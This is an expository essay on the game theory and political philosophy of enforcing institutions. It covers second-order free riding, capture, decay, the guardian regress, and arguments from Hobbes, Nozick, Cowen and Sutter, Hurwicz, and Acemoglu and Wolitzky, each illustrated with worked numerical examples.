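# What keeps the institutions that make good values competitive stable: capture, decay and replacement

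## Why institutions that reward good conduct need protection themselves

Many arrangements exist to reward honest or cooperative conduct. A seller on an online marketplace ships the goods because buyers will rate the sale. A farmer takes only his share of the irrigation water because the village pays someone to watch the gates. An enforcing institution is any body, platform or rating system that changes payoffs so that good conduct does at least as well as bad conduct.

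Institutions that reward good conduct need money, members and staff, and those that attract more of these tend to last longer. This selection among institutions is called second-order selection, to distinguish it from the selection that institutions carry out among the people and firms they govern. The two can favour different things. For example, a rating site can prosper by selling good ratings.

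### Two ways for good values to lose

In a public talk in July 2025 on the very long-run future after advanced AI, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguished two problems that people often confuse. In the easier one, competition leaves every party worse off than they would have been under some other achievable outcome. For example, two states in an arms race both pay for large arsenals, though both would prefer that each kept a small one and spent the savings elsewhere. No party wants the waste, so they can coordinate to avoid it if they can make credible and stable commitments.

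The harder problem, which remains even where nothing is wasted, is that good values may themselves be a competitive disadvantage. Writers on AI use the term "strategy-stealing assumption" for the opposite idea, that agents with good values have no inherent disadvantage because they can copy whatever their rivals do to gain power and differ only in how they eventually use it. Carlsmith suspects that this is false in important cases. Someone who refuses to lie cannot copy a rival who wins by lying, and someone who protects the weak has a vulnerability that a more callous rival lacks. His extreme case is an agent with "locust-like" values, which wants only to grow and to consume resources as fast as possible. It might burn up a whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner, and no bargain would stop it, because consuming resources this way is its goal.

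An enforcing institution can help with both problems. It can make commitments credible. For example, a state will sign an arms treaty more readily if inspectors would catch the other side cheating. It can also cancel some of the advantages of bad conduct. Refusing to lie is less of a disadvantage in a trade where liars lose their licences. For locust-like values, Carlsmith thinks that someone may have to constrain the competition itself, which also takes an enforcer. But the enforcer faces a different danger in each case. Where competition is merely wasteful, everyone under the institution wants it to work, though each would like somebody else to pay for it. Where bad conduct has the advantage, an agent who would win without the institution has a reason to weaken it.

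### How enforcement changes what pays

In his Nobel Prize lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the economist Hurwicz (2007) explained what an enforcer has to achieve. Rules on paper describe legal moves and their outcomes, but people can also make illegal moves. What he called the true game includes both kinds of move and their actual consequences. Enforcement succeeds when illegal moves in the true game are less attractive than legal ones. Hurwicz did not require obedience to be the better choice regardless of what others do, because a normally law-abiding person may lose out by obeying once everyone else is cheating.

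Most of the formal work on the subject uses the public goods game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a version in which each player puts either nothing or a fixed sum into a common store. The contributions grow by a factor greater than one, and all the players share the total equally, whether they contributed or not. If the factor is smaller than the number of players, each contributor gets back only part of her own contribution. Each player therefore does better by keeping her money, although all would be richer if everyone contributed than if no one did.

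Universal free riding is then the game's only Nash equilibrium, a state in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. This equilibrium is bad for everybody. A Nash equilibrium also does not enforce itself. Economists sometimes claim that it does because nobody profits by departing from it, but Hurwicz objected that this calculation covers only the legal moves and assumes that someone collects the payments and delivers the promised outcomes.

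Repeated dealings can partly replace an enforcer, because people who will meet again can punish cheating by refusing to cooperate later. The strength of that threat depends on the discount factor, the present value of one unit of payoff received next round. Rasmusen (2005), in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, gives an example in which two players earn 5 each per round while both cooperate. A player who cheats earns 10 once and nothing afterwards, because the other player never cooperates again. With a discount factor of δ, steady cooperation is worth 5/(1 − δ), which equals 10 when δ is 0.5, so a player who values next round's money at less than half of today's will cheat. A constant chance that the game ends after each round has much the same effect as impatience, so an inspector who expects to leave office soon has less to lose from taking a bribe.

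However, patience does not guarantee good conduct. The folk theorem shows that if players are patient enough and the game has no known last round, almost any pattern of play can be an equilibrium, including permanent cheating.

Groups can also punish offenders in two main ways. Under peer punishment, individuals see what others did and then pay to reduce an offender's payoff. Under pool punishment, members pay in advance into a common fund that punishes offenders. *The evolution of sanctioning institutions* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2015) compares the fund to a county that has to pay its sheriff even if nobody commits a crime. Peer punishment is cheaper, since it costs nothing once everyone cooperates, but some players abuse it to punish people who contributed as much as they did or more, which is called antisocial punishment.

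Peer punishment also has a less obvious weakness. When everyone in a group contributes, nobody can tell which members would punish an offender and which would not. Those who would not are second-order free riders, who cooperate but do not help pay for punishing people who don't. *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues, 2011) points out that their number can drift upward by chance, unchecked, until outright free riders can move in without risk. A fund that pays for punishment exposes second-order free riders, since its accounts show who has paid. But *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017) notes that people who pay into the fund always earn less than cooperators who do not, unless something else makes up the difference.

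### Five neighbours and a guard

In an invented example, five neighbours each decide whether to put 10 into a common project that doubles the money and splits it equally among all five. If everyone contributes, each receives 20 and nets 10. If one neighbour holds back while the other four contribute, that neighbour receives a fifth of 80, which is 16, without paying anything. A contribution of 10 returns only 4 to the person who makes it, so each neighbour is always 6 better off holding back than contributing. But if all five hold back, each nets 0 instead of 10.

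Now they hire a guard. Each pays a fee of 1, which adds 2 to the fine the guard levies on a free rider. When everyone contributes and pays, each nets 9. A free rider still takes 16, but the other four fees put the fine at 8, which leaves her with 8, less than she would get by contributing.

The fee is the weak point, because a neighbour who contributes her 10 but skips the fee nets 10, one more than the neighbours who pay. Everybody paying is therefore not a Nash equilibrium. The table shows the outcomes for a neighbour who does not pay the fee when the other four all contribute to the project.

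| Others who pay the fee | Fine on a free rider | She nets by free riding | She nets by contributing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| 3 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 10 |
| 0 | 0 | 16 | 10 |

Holding back gains a person 6, so the fine must exceed 6 to deter it. When only three people still pay for the guard, free riding and contributing both yield 10. When only two pay, free riding yields 12 and contributing still yields 10, so contributions to the project start to fall as well. Until then, everyone has kept contributing to the project, and some have only stopped paying for a guard who seemed to have nothing to do.

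A second fine, on neighbours who skip the fee, fixes this, but someone must levy it. If the fine is 2, a neighbour who skips the fee ends up with 8 and one who pays it ends up with 9, so universal payment becomes a Nash equilibrium.

*Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders* (Perc, 2012) found the same tipping point in a simulation of players on a grid who copy more successful neighbours. Fee payers survived only if the fine for not paying exceeded the fee. With a fee of 1, and non-payers fined half as much as outright free riders, the payers died out when the full fine was 1.99 and drove out the non-payers when it was 2.01. Laboratory results were broadly similar. Zhang and colleagues let 238 students in Vienna, in 18 groups, choose each round between games with peer punishment, pool punishment or no punishment. Pool punishment prevailed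 in six of the nine groups whose fund also fined non-payers, and in none of the nine whose fund did not.

In both studies the fines arrive automatically. No player is the guard, and Zhang and colleagues deliberately left out the possibility of bribing one.

### Capture, decay and replacement

The five neighbours are an example of decay, in which an institution loses its effect without any takeover, through unpaid upkeep, lost trust or changed circumstances. Perc tracks decay with an account balance, which stays positive while the fees cover the cost of punishing every free rider. In favourable conditions the balance stayed positive even when half the population free rode on the public good, but it failed when even a tiny share of people contributed to the good and skipped the fee. If this carries over to real institutions, the main threat comes from members who otherwise behave well but see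 no need to pay for enforcement.

Capture is control of an enforcing institution by those it should restrain, or by insiders who use it for private gain. Suppose the neighbours' guard takes bribes. A free rider whom the guard ignores keeps her 16, while contributing and paying would net her 9, so any bribe below 7 leaves her better off. The bribed guard also earns more than an honest one. *Supervised tax compliance and evasion from a spatial evolutionary game perspective* (2026) models regulators who imitate whichever colleagues earn most. When hiding corruption costs nothing, corrupt regulators earn more than fair ones, and the fair ones disappear. Fair regulators take over more easily when hiding corruption is expensive. Officials who care about something besides income might well resist for longer.

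Replacing the people in a captured institution may not end the capture. In the model in *Corruption as a self-sustained collective state in political systems* (2026), corruption and the network of relationships that supports it reinforce each other. Above a critical threshold, the system tends to return to its old state after a change of personnel, unless reformers also change what holds the network together.

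Competitive replacement is the loss of members or business to a rival institution. The rival may be better or merely laxer, and payoffs alone may not show which. For example, a second group next door to the five neighbours might charge no fee. As long as all its members contribute, they earn 10, while members of the guarded group earn 9. The second group has no defence against free riders, but by the time one appears, the guarded group may already have lost the people whose fees paid its guard. If a rival ran an equally effective guard on a fee of 0.50, its members would earn 9.50 and everyone would be right to move there, but a newcomer who compared last year's earnings would still rank the unguarded group first.

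### The guardian regress

The Roman satirist Juvenal asked who will guard the guards themselves. He was writing about husbands who put their wives under watch, and he meant that the watchmen were no more trustworthy than the wives. Some five centuries earlier, Glaucon in Plato's *Republic* had called it absurd that a guardian should need a guard. Hurwicz compared the two and drew out the problem in Juvenal's version, known as the guardian regress. If guards need guards, the second set needs a third, and so on without end. No society has an infinite supply of guardians, so enforcement looks impossible.

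In game theory, fining people who skip a fee is itself a service that somebody has to provide, so people can free ride on that too. Sasaki, Uchida and colleagues (2014), in *Evolution of sanctioning systems and opting out of games of life*, add that under peer punishment, free riders get harder to detect with each level of punishment, because they differ from loyal members only in neglecting the last duty, which comes up least often. They also find that pool punishment is circular. The fund punishes people for not paying into it, but not paying counts as an offence only once people have accepted the fund.

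Adding another level of guards can also create conflict over what to punish. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), players can see one another's strategies and either share or take. Some take from anyone who shares unconditionally, reasoning that indiscriminate generosity helps offenders. Others protect the unconditionally generous and take from anyone who exploits them, so each group punishes what the other demands.

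Most models of pool punishment stop the regress by assumption. *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods* (2015) explicitly assumes that a central authority, once established, has exclusive control of the incentives and rules out free riding above the second order. Sigmund and colleagues say that they did not specify who guards the guardians. The second fine in the neighbours' example has the same gap, since it restores payment only because levying it costs nothing and nobody can bribe the person who levies it.

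There are four main answers to the regress. The first is that enforcement has to end in a single final authority that nobody else guards. The second is that enforcers can guard each other, in a closed circle or with voters as the last check, as Hurwicz himself proposed, so no such authority is needed. The third is that competition keeps an institution honest because its members can leave for a rival. The fourth is that formal punishment works only where most people already share norms that support it, and that these norms also restrain the enforcers.

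## The case that enforcement must end in one authority

Thomas Hobbes made the best-known argument for a final authority around the time of the English Civil War. In *Leviathan. The Second Part* (1651; online edition 1999), he argued that people can have lasting peace only if they give all their power to one man or one assembly, which he called the sovereign. The sovereign makes no agreement with the subjects and so cannot break one. If there were an agreement, and subjects disagreed about whether the sovereign had broken it, there would be no judge to settle the dispute and they would have to fight. Course notes on Hobbes from Pomona College describe the lack of a judge as his best argument.

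### Hobbes's regress

In chapter 29 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes attacked the opinion that a sovereign should be subject to the law. Someone would have to judge and punish a sovereign who broke it, he argued, and that person would be a new sovereign, who would need a third to punish him, and so on without end.

1. A limit on a ruler's power is effective only if someone can decide when the ruler has broken it and can enforce that decision.
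2. If the ruler decides, the limit has no force, because a person who can excuse himself from a rule is free of it.
3. If each subject decides separately, subjects will disagree, and without a common judge they can settle the disagreement only by force.
4. If a separate judge decides and can punish the ruler, the judge now ranks above the ruler.
5. If the judge's power is limited too, someone must judge those limits, and the same problem arises one level up. This cannot go on forever.
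6. If the judge's power is unlimited, the judge is the sovereign.
7. Any government that can settle disputes about its own powers therefore contains one authority that nobody can hold to a limit.

Suppose the five neighbours agree that their guard may never fine anyone more than 8, but the guard then fines a neighbour 12 and claims that she held back twice. If the guard has the last word, the cap does not constrain the guard. If each neighbour decides for herself, some will side with the guard and others will stop paying. They could appoint a magistrate with the power to dismiss the guard, but then they would have to trust the magistrate.

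Hobbes accepted that the final authority might rule badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy* explains that he thought almost any government was better than civil war, and that governments without absolute power tend to collapse into it. He also argued, at the end of chapter 18, that rulers have little to gain from weakening their subjects, because their own strength depends on their subjects. This discourages rulers from ruining the country but does little to stop them from taking bribes.

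### Subjects as the final judges

Hobbes did not manage to take all judgement away from subjects. He allowed them to resist a sovereign who threatens their lives, and he held that their duty to obey ends when the sovereign can no longer protect them.

The philosopher Jean Hampton pressed this point in *Hobbes and the Social Contract Tradition* (1986). In her account, which *Hampton's justificatory strategy* (2012) summarizes, Hobbes's argument requires people to give up all their rights and become like slaves to the sovereign. But subjects who may decide whether the sovereign still protects them have kept a right to judge the sovereign, and they can withdraw their obedience if they decide it does not. That makes the subjects the final judges, which premise 3 was supposed to rule out. Bishop Bramhall, a contemporary of Hobbes, had already raised this worry when he called *Leviathan* a "Rebell's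 Catechism".

Hampton's objection also fits how rulers hold power. No king can personally coerce a whole country. He needs soldiers and tax collectors who follow his orders, and they can stop. A defender of Hobbes can answer that one soldier who stops will be punished by the others, so disobedience works only when many people disobey at once, and each of them has to guess what the rest will do. Mass disobedience is a real but crude check on a ruler, and the threat of it will rarely stop an official from taking bribes.

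### Divided government

A different reply is that each dispute needs a final decision, but one body need not make all of these decisions. A court can have the last word on whether a tax is legal, while a legislature decides how much to spend and voters decide who sits in the legislature. Premise 4 assumes that anyone who can overrule a ruler on one question ranks above the ruler on every question. This is false under a constitution that assigns different questions to different bodies.

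In *Hobbes on sovereignty*, course notes from Pomona College in 2008, Michael Green thinks that whether Hobbes is right depends on what "sovereign" means. If it means the government as a whole, Hobbes has a point, because no outside party judges the government, and a citizen who wants a judge has to go to one the state appointed. If it means one part of the government, the argument looks weak, because the three branches of the US government can each limit the others, and Green considers that system stable enough.

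Hobbes expected divided government to fail. He wrote that if one body raises money, another commands the army and a third must consent to the laws, the country has three factions instead of one government. For example, the body that controls taxes can leave the army unpaid. In England, Parliament had claimed control over taxes, and the country fell into civil war.

Green suggests that Hobbes's real doubt was practical. An institution strong enough to enforce limits on a ruler would also be worth capturing for anyone who wanted the ruler's power. If so, the regress is a question of how often such institutions are captured, not a matter of logic. Divided governments also have a weakness that Hobbes would recognize, which is that their branches can disagree about who decides. This happens when a court strikes down a law and the legislature denies that the court had any right to. A written constitution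 can settle the disagreement only as long as enough officials follow it.

### From private protection to a monopoly

The economic argument for a final authority starts by supposing that there is no government and that people buy protection from competing agencies. The American philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known version in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). When clients of two agencies have a dispute, the agencies may fight. If one of them usually wins, the loser's clients switch to it. If each is stronger close to its own base, clients move or switch until each agency controls a territory. If they are evenly matched, they tire of fighting and agree to accept the decisions of a common court. In all three cases, nearly everyone in an area ends up under one system of enforcement, which Nozick called the dominant protective agency, although nobody set out to create it.

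In *Law as a Public Good*, the economist Tyler Cowen (1992) gave a different reason to expect a monopoly. Defenders of private protection, such as David Friedman, expect agencies to avoid fighting by arbitrating their clients' disputes. Cowen argued that agencies able to arbitrate together can also collude. He compared them to firms in a network industry, where competitors have to cooperate to do business at all, such as banks that issue the same credit card and rely on a shared payment system.

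Cartels usually fail because members secretly cheat or because new firms undercut them. But a network of firms can expel cheats and refuse to admit newcomers, and a firm outside it may get no business. If protection works this way, the agencies that sell it could together become something like a state, with the power to tax. In *Rejoinder to David Friedman on the Economics of Anarchy*, Cowen complained that Friedman inconsistently assumed agencies would cooperate to keep the peace but never against their customers.

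### The confrontation game

Cowen and Sutter (2005), in *Conflict, Cooperation and Competition in Anarchy*, made the argument more precise with a simple game. A client of an agency called Able accuses a client of another agency, Baker, of violating her rights. Each agency can challenge, which means backing its own client by force if necessary, or back down. An agency does best if it challenges and the other backs down. If the other agency challenges, backing down is better than fighting, because a fight costs more than one client is worth. The table shows one ranking that fits this description, from 4 for the best outcome to 1 for the worst, with Able's payoff first. Only the order of the payoffs matters.

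| | Baker challenges | Baker backs down |
|---|---|---|
| Able challenges | 1, 1 | 4, 2 |
| Able backs down | 2, 4 | 3, 3 |

If Able expects Baker to challenge, Able gets 2 by backing down and 1 by challenging. If Able expects Baker to back down, Able gets 4 by challenging and 3 by backing down. The same holds for Baker. The game therefore has two Nash equilibria in which neither side randomizes, one where only Able backs down and one where only Baker does.

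Both equilibria are peaceful, but neither depends on which client is in the right. If Able's client is the victim, one of the two equilibria lets the offender keep what he took. Repetition can make things worse by giving both agencies more reason to fight early on, because an agency that wins the first few confrontations may get its way in all the later ones. An agency that always backs down will also lose its customers, so the market becomes more concentrated, as in Nozick's account.

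Arbitration can improve on this. Suppose an arbitrator looks at the evidence and rules for Able, and Baker expects Able to act on the ruling. Baker then gets 2 by complying and 1 by fighting, so it complies. Able expects this, so it presses its claim and gets 4. Neither gains by ignoring a ruling that the other will follow. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium, because both players tie their moves to a shared signal. But the two original equilibria still exist. If Baker will fight regardless of the ruling, Able still does better by backing down.

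To enforce rulings, the agencies need to agree on who belongs to the network, who may arbitrate and what rules apply. They also need a way to replace bad arbitrators and punish members who defy a ruling. Cowen and Sutter's case depends on these arrangements, because members can use the same votes and penalties against outsiders.

### How a network shuts out a newcomer

Cowen and Sutter imagine a new agency, Young Guns, trying to enter the market. The agencies already in the network would all prefer less competition, so they vote not to admit it. The network then forbids its members to arbitrate with outside agencies and tells them to stand firm in every dispute with Young Guns. If Young Guns expects a challenge each time, its best response is to back down each time, but customers will not pay for an agency that never wins. If it fights instead, its costs will be higher than its rivals'.

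The weak link is the member that actually has the dispute. If Able fights Young Guns, it bears the cost and the whole network gets the benefit. Able might prefer to make a quiet deal. Cowen and Sutter give several reasons why it might stand firm anyway:

- The other members can expel Able, which would leave it in the same position as Young Guns.
- They can stop hiring any arbitrator who handles cases for outsiders. This also makes secret deals easier to detect, since it is simpler to watch a few arbitrators than every agency.
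- If Able backs down, its own customers may leave for members that do not.
- If the dispute turns violent, other members can help Able and share the cost.

In a milder version, the network offers Young Guns arbitration with a biased arbitrator, who gives it just enough to make fighting not worthwhile. Members can also threaten each other with expulsion. If two-thirds of them can expel a member, a majority that bans drugs could force the one agency that permits drugs to change its laws.

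Cowen and Sutter do not claim that such a network could fix prices right away. Members would still be tempted to undercut each other, price cuts are hard to observe, and expelling several members at once would be expensive. They think price competition might end later if a core group of agencies managed to impose taxes, but they call this more speculative.

### Is arbitration different from a cartel?

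Caplan and Stringham (2003), in *Networks, Law, and the Paradox of Cooperation*, replied that Cowen had conflated two kinds of cooperation. Arbitration is self-enforcing because each agency is better off settling a dispute than fighting over it, whereas each member of a cartel gains by breaking the agreement while the others keep it. Agencies could therefore arbitrate their disputes without being able to sustain a cartel.

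Bryan Caplan had drawn a similar distinction ten years earlier, using the example of a boycott, in *Outline of a Critique of Tyler Cowen's "Law as a Public Good"* (1993). A firm will refuse to deal with a violent outlaw for its own safety, without pressure from others. But refusing a profitable deal with a peaceful newcomer costs the firm money and mainly benefits its competitors.

Caplan also doubted that protection agencies would form a strong network. Most crime is local, so an agency in Los Angeles would rarely need to deal with one in Boston. Cases also differ from one another, so a central system would help less than it does with credit cards, where one computer can process millions of nearly identical payments. An agency expelled from the network could still sell patrols and building security. He expected perhaps twenty firms in a large city, dealing with each other through separate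 contracts. He presented these points as speculation.

Cowen and Sutter conceded that collusion takes more organization than arbitration, but they thought the difference was smaller than Caplan and Stringham supposed. Arbitration is not a simple convention like driving on the right. Shutting out a newcomer also differs from fixing prices, because a firm that breaks a price agreement wins customers, while an agency that gives in to Young Guns may lose them.

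This last point is the strongest part of their answer, but it depends on the newcomer giving way. If Young Guns has enough money and a reputation for never backing down, Able faces a choice between 1 and 2 and would rather settle. The network is much more effective against weak newcomers than strong ones, and a strong one might come from a neighbouring city, where it already has clients and guards.

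Real networks offer some evidence for each side. In nineteenth-century New England, the Suffolk Bank of Boston ran a clearing system for other banks, some of which found it too strict and high-handed. When a rival opened in 1858, many of them left for it. Cowen and Sutter point instead to merchant guilds, which organized to protect traders and often went on to restrict entry, and to the National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), which governs American college sports. Colleges formed the NCAA in the early 1900s to limit violence in football. In 1952 it adopted penalties for colleges that paid their players, and for decades it capped players' compensation at tuition, room and board while major programmes earned millions. A rival association existed but did not break the cartel.

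The NCAA's limits have since weakened, largely because of antitrust law. The US Supreme Court ruled against some of them in 2021, and a settlement approved in 2025 allowed colleges to pay athletes directly. Antitrust law may also explain some of the competition among banks that issue the same credit card, as Caplan acknowledged. But none of these networks had an army. A bank that left the Suffolk system risked losing business, while an agency that left a protection network might have to fight its former partners.

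### Private law under a central antitrust power

The economist Robin Hanson's *Law as a Regulated Private Good* (2000) proposed a compromise in which private firms would make, judge and enforce the law, while a central government prevented them from colluding. Hanson agreed with Friedman that outlaw agencies would probably lose customers, and with Caplan that ordinary legal business might need little collusion. But he argued that the harm from successful collusion could be so large that even a small chance of it would put most people off. The same government would handle national defence, since defending people against colluding agencies and against invaders requires similar means.

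Hanson's proposal would keep most enforcement competitive, but it needs a central power strong enough to defeat any alliance of private agencies, and such a power could also take over their business. Hanson saw this objection and replied that public opinion roughly limits what governments do, so a government might stay within defence and antitrust if the public regarded these as its only legitimate functions. He admitted that this might not last. If the public always comes to favour about as much government as there is now, any arrangement, even fully private law, will end up with that much, because customers would want their agencies to behave like governments.

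### Centralization as a tendency and as a remedy

Even if enforcement tends to become centralized, centralization may not solve the guardian regress. Nozick, Cowen and Sutter mostly argue that enforcement tends to centralize. Cowen and Sutter add that governments exist all over the world, which suggests that centralized power arises easily. Newhard, who is sympathetic to private protection, replies in *On the Conspicuous Absence of Private Defense* (2016) that the absence of private protection agencies does not prove that they cannot survive. Existing states claim all the land and would probably attack them, so a stateless order might be stable once established and still have no chance to start. But he acknowledges that most economic research on the question goes against it.

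Even if power tends to centralize, the regress may remain. In Cowen and Sutter's story, the agencies gain their monopoly by excluding rivals and then forcing customers to pay, which is capture by insiders. Cowen and Sutter present this as a reason to fear anarchy and do not suggest that the resulting ruler would be honest. Hobbes's argument, if it works, shows that someone must have the last word, but not that this person will use it to reward good conduct. In the example of the five neighbours, a free rider gains by paying the guard any bribe below 7. Giving the guard the last word leaves that gain unchanged and removes the magistrate who might have dismissed the guard for taking the money.

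A central authority also consists of people who have to deal with each other. In the Independent Institute's summary of the anthology *Anarchy and the Law*, Alfred Cuzan argues that a government monopoly on force merely replaces one form of anarchy with another. The head of a state can punish a corrupt minister, but only with the help of other officials, and no higher power makes those officials keep their word to the head of state or to each other. The same would be true of a singleton (Nick Bostrom's term for a single decision-making agency at the highest level of a world order) made up of many agents with different interests.

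## The case that enforcers can guard one another

If the officials of a state can make each other keep their promises without anyone above them, other enforcers may be able to do the same. Hurwicz thought many already do, and observed in his Nobel lecture that officials enforce a lot of rules fairly well.

### Hurwicz's circle of guards

An enforcer is also a player in Hurwicz's true game, so whether she takes a bribe depends on what she wants and what would happen to her afterwards. Some people would refuse out of conviction. Hurwicz called them intervenors if they also have enough power, money or public respect to discourage misconduct by the guardians below them. He thought such people exist but are rare, and gave the example of judges who honestly try to apply the constitution as they understand it. An intervenor at the top of a hierarchy ends the regress because she needs no guard. She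 is hard to identify, though, because a corrupt candidate has good reason to pose as an honest one.

Hurwicz thought enforcement could also work without intervenors. Elected supervisors have a reason to discipline police officers who take bribes, because voters can remove the supervisors from office. Ambition can have a similar effect. Hurwicz described an agency whose members took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, who passed a share up to theirs. Senior judicial officials, who were not elected, broke up the scheme with a sting operation that advanced their careers.

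Guards can also watch each other in a circle. Guard 1 watches a treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 also watches guard 3. No guard ranks above the others, so Hobbes's problem of who judges the highest judge does not arise.

Hurwicz said that the circle succeeds if watching someone is enough to make them behave truthfully. But watching takes effort, and guard 2 may prefer to sleep. The guards may also agree to steal the treasure together. If the treasure is worth 90 and a guard earns 10 for reporting a theft, each of the three guards gets 30 by sharing it but only 10 by reporting the other two.

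Anyone who sets up such an arrangement also has to foresee the illegal moves. Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2018), in *The Hurwicz Program, Past and Suggestions for the Future*, point out that the delegates who wrote the US constitution could not list every action open to the people who would live under it, and that much of their debate was about which outcomes a given set of rules would produce.

### Bribery along a chain of monitors

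The economist Bruno Strulovici thinks the circle is vulnerable to collusion, partly because each guard has indirect control over his own guard. In *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (2021), he studied a chain of monitors instead. A monitor can pay to investigate a suspect. If he accuses the suspect, he earns a reward and the suspect pays a fine. A second monitor then checks whether the accusation was honest, a third checks the second, and so on. A monitor who finds real evidence can offer to hide it in return for a bribe.

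Someone who faces a fine of 10 will pay up to 10 to avoid it, so the monitor needs a reward of at least 10 to turn the bribe down. But a reward that large tempts monitors to skip the investigation and accuse people blindly, so false accusers must be fined too. This fine has to be larger than the reward a false accuser hopes to collect, because investigations sometimes miss the truth and he may escape. The next monitor then needs an even larger reward to refuse a bribe from him.

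The rewards therefore grow along the chain. For example, if an investigation costs 1 and uncovers wrongdoing half the time, and rewards cannot exceed 10, Strulovici's formula requires each reward to be about 5 per cent larger than the last. A reward of 1 would pass the limit after 45 levels. A monitor who cannot be paid enough will not investigate honestly, so the monitor before him has no reason to be honest either, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the person who watches the original suspect.

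Strulovici argues that no one guards the guardians when monitors have no ethical motives, rewards and punishments are limited, and neighbours in the chain can make corrupt deals. He takes this to show how much institutions depend on ethical people, such as Hurwicz's intervenors. He also notes that putting several monitors at each level might make collusion harder.

### Monitors who would bear the loss

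Many real monitors, unlike Strulovici's, lose something when a crime goes unpunished. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had managed shared pastures, forests and irrigation systems for generations. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she concluded that where these arrangements lasted, the monitors were either the users themselves or people accountable to them.

In some of the irrigation systems Elinor Ostrom described, farmers take water in turn. A farmer whose turn is ending would like to go on a little longer, and the next farmer, who is already waiting, would like to start early. Each stops the other just by being there, so watching takes almost no extra effort.

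Bribery is also harder in this arrangement. If the next hour of water is worth 6 to the farmer who is waiting, she will not give it up for less than 6. The other farmer gains from the deal only if the water is worth more than that to him, in which case he has bought it rather than stolen it. A hired guard, by contrast, loses nothing by letting someone take the water, so even a small bribe may be enough. However, two farmers can still collude against a third further down the canal, or make the same mistake, for example if both rely on a faulty gauge that shows plenty of water.

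### A guard who depends on the group's cooperation

A hired guard can have a stake in the group too, if his income depends on its members continuing to cooperate. In *Sustaining Cooperation* (2020), the economists Acemoglu and Wolitzky worked out when this is enough to keep a guard honest. Their basic model has one guard and k producers. In each round, every producer chooses an amount of effort x, which lowers her own payoff by x and raises everyone else's, including the guard's, by f(x). The guard can then punish a producer, which lowers his payoff by y and hers by g(y). Everyone sees what everyone else does.

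If a producer shirks, the guard punishes her once, and in the next round everybody carries on as before. If the guard fails to punish her, all the producers stop cooperating for good. This works if two conditions hold:

- **Producers:** A producer who shirks saves x and suffers g(y). She will not shirk if x ≤ g(y).
- **The guard:** Punishing costs him y once. If he fails to punish, he loses k·f(x) in every later round. With a discount factor of δ, those losses are worth δ + δ² + δ³ and so on, or δ/(1 − δ), times k·f(x). He will therefore punish if y ≤ [δ/(1 − δ)]·k·f(x).

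The scheme supports the most effort when both conditions hold exactly. Suppose one of the five neighbours becomes the guard and the other four produce, so k = 4. Let δ = 0.5, f(x) = x/(1 + x) and g(y) = 2 ln(1 + y). The two conditions become x = 2 ln(1 + y) and y = 4x/(1 + x), and the solution is x ≈ 2.74 and y ≈ 2.93.

The neighbours would not want this much effort. Once x is greater than 1, an extra unit of effort lowers a producer's payoff by 1 and raises the combined payoff of the other four people by less than 1. The neighbours can also reach x = 1 without a guard, so appointing one would only leave them with one fewer producer. If all five produce and everyone stops cooperating after any offence, the most effort they can sustain is given by x = δ·4·f(x), which gives x = 1 when δ = 0.5.

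A less patient group needs the guard more, as the table shows for δ = 0.3. The last row assumes that the neighbours choose x = 1 when they have a guard.

| | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Most effort without a guard | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Most effort with a guard | 2.74 | 1.38 |
| Group's total payoff per round without a guard | 5.0 | 2.3 |
| Group's total payoff per round with a guard | 4.0 | 4.0 |

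The difference comes from timing. Without a guard, an offender loses only future benefits, and an impatient person cares little about those. A guard can hurt her immediately. The guard must also care about the future, but he weighs a single loss against the benefits of all later rounds.

### Why withdrawing cooperation can weaken the guard

If the guard punishes an offender and the other producers also withhold their effort for a while, the total punishment can be weaker than the guard's alone. The guard benefits from that effort too, and it is his reward for punishing. If the producers withhold something worth 1 to the offender, the guard also loses 1, so the most he is willing to spend on punishment falls by 1. The combined punishment is weaker if that last unit of spending would have hurt the offender by more than 1.

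Acemoglu and Wolitzky proved that punishment by the guard alone supports the most cooperation if every unit he is willing to spend hurts the offender by at least 1. In the neighbours' example, this is true as long as y is no more than 1. When δ = 0.3, the guard will spend at most 0.99, so the condition just holds and the others should not withhold anything.

When δ = 0.5, the guard will spend up to 2.93, and his last unit of spending hurts the offender by only 0.51. By the theorem, a mixed punishment then works better, in which the guard punishes the offender and she works for one round while the others do nothing. This lowers the most the guard will spend to 1.92, but it raises the most effort the group can sustain from x ≈ 2.74 under the simple scheme to 3.29.

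### Bribes, mistakes and empty threats

Acemoglu and Wolitzky's guard can misbehave by letting an offender off, perhaps for a bribe, and may do so even though everyone sees it. Among the less patient neighbours, working at x = 1, the guard loses 0.65 by hurting an offender by 1 but preserves future benefits worth 0.86 to him, so a bribe of more than 0.21 leaves him better off. The offender would pay up to 0.79, because she would lose 1 if punished but only 0.21 if cooperation ended. A bribe between those amounts benefits them both and harms the other three producers.

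With δ = 0.5, the guard would want more than 1.35 and the offender would offer at most 0.50, so no deal is possible. Even the impatient pair would need a way to trust each other. If the offender pays first, the guard does better by punishing her anyway, and if she promises to pay afterwards, she has no reason to do so. Acemoglu and Wolitzky reach a different conclusion from Strulovici partly because they assume that nobody can enforce such promises, while he assumes that corrupt deals hold.

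A guard makes the group safer against isolated mistakes. If any offence ends all cooperation, a single slip by a producer causes a collapse. With a guard, cooperation collapses only if a producer slips and the guard fails to respond. If each happens one time in a hundred, independently, the chance of a collapse falls from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand. But the mistakes may not be independent. A false rumour that the guard takes bribes could convince everyone at once, and the group would then stop cooperating even though the guard was honest.

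The threat to stop cooperating may also be empty, because carrying it out would hurt everyone. After the guard has failed, all the producers would be better off if they forgave him and started again. A guard who expects this has no reason to punish anybody. Acemoglu and Wolitzky mention that other economists have made this objection to similar threats. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's own basic model does not answer it.

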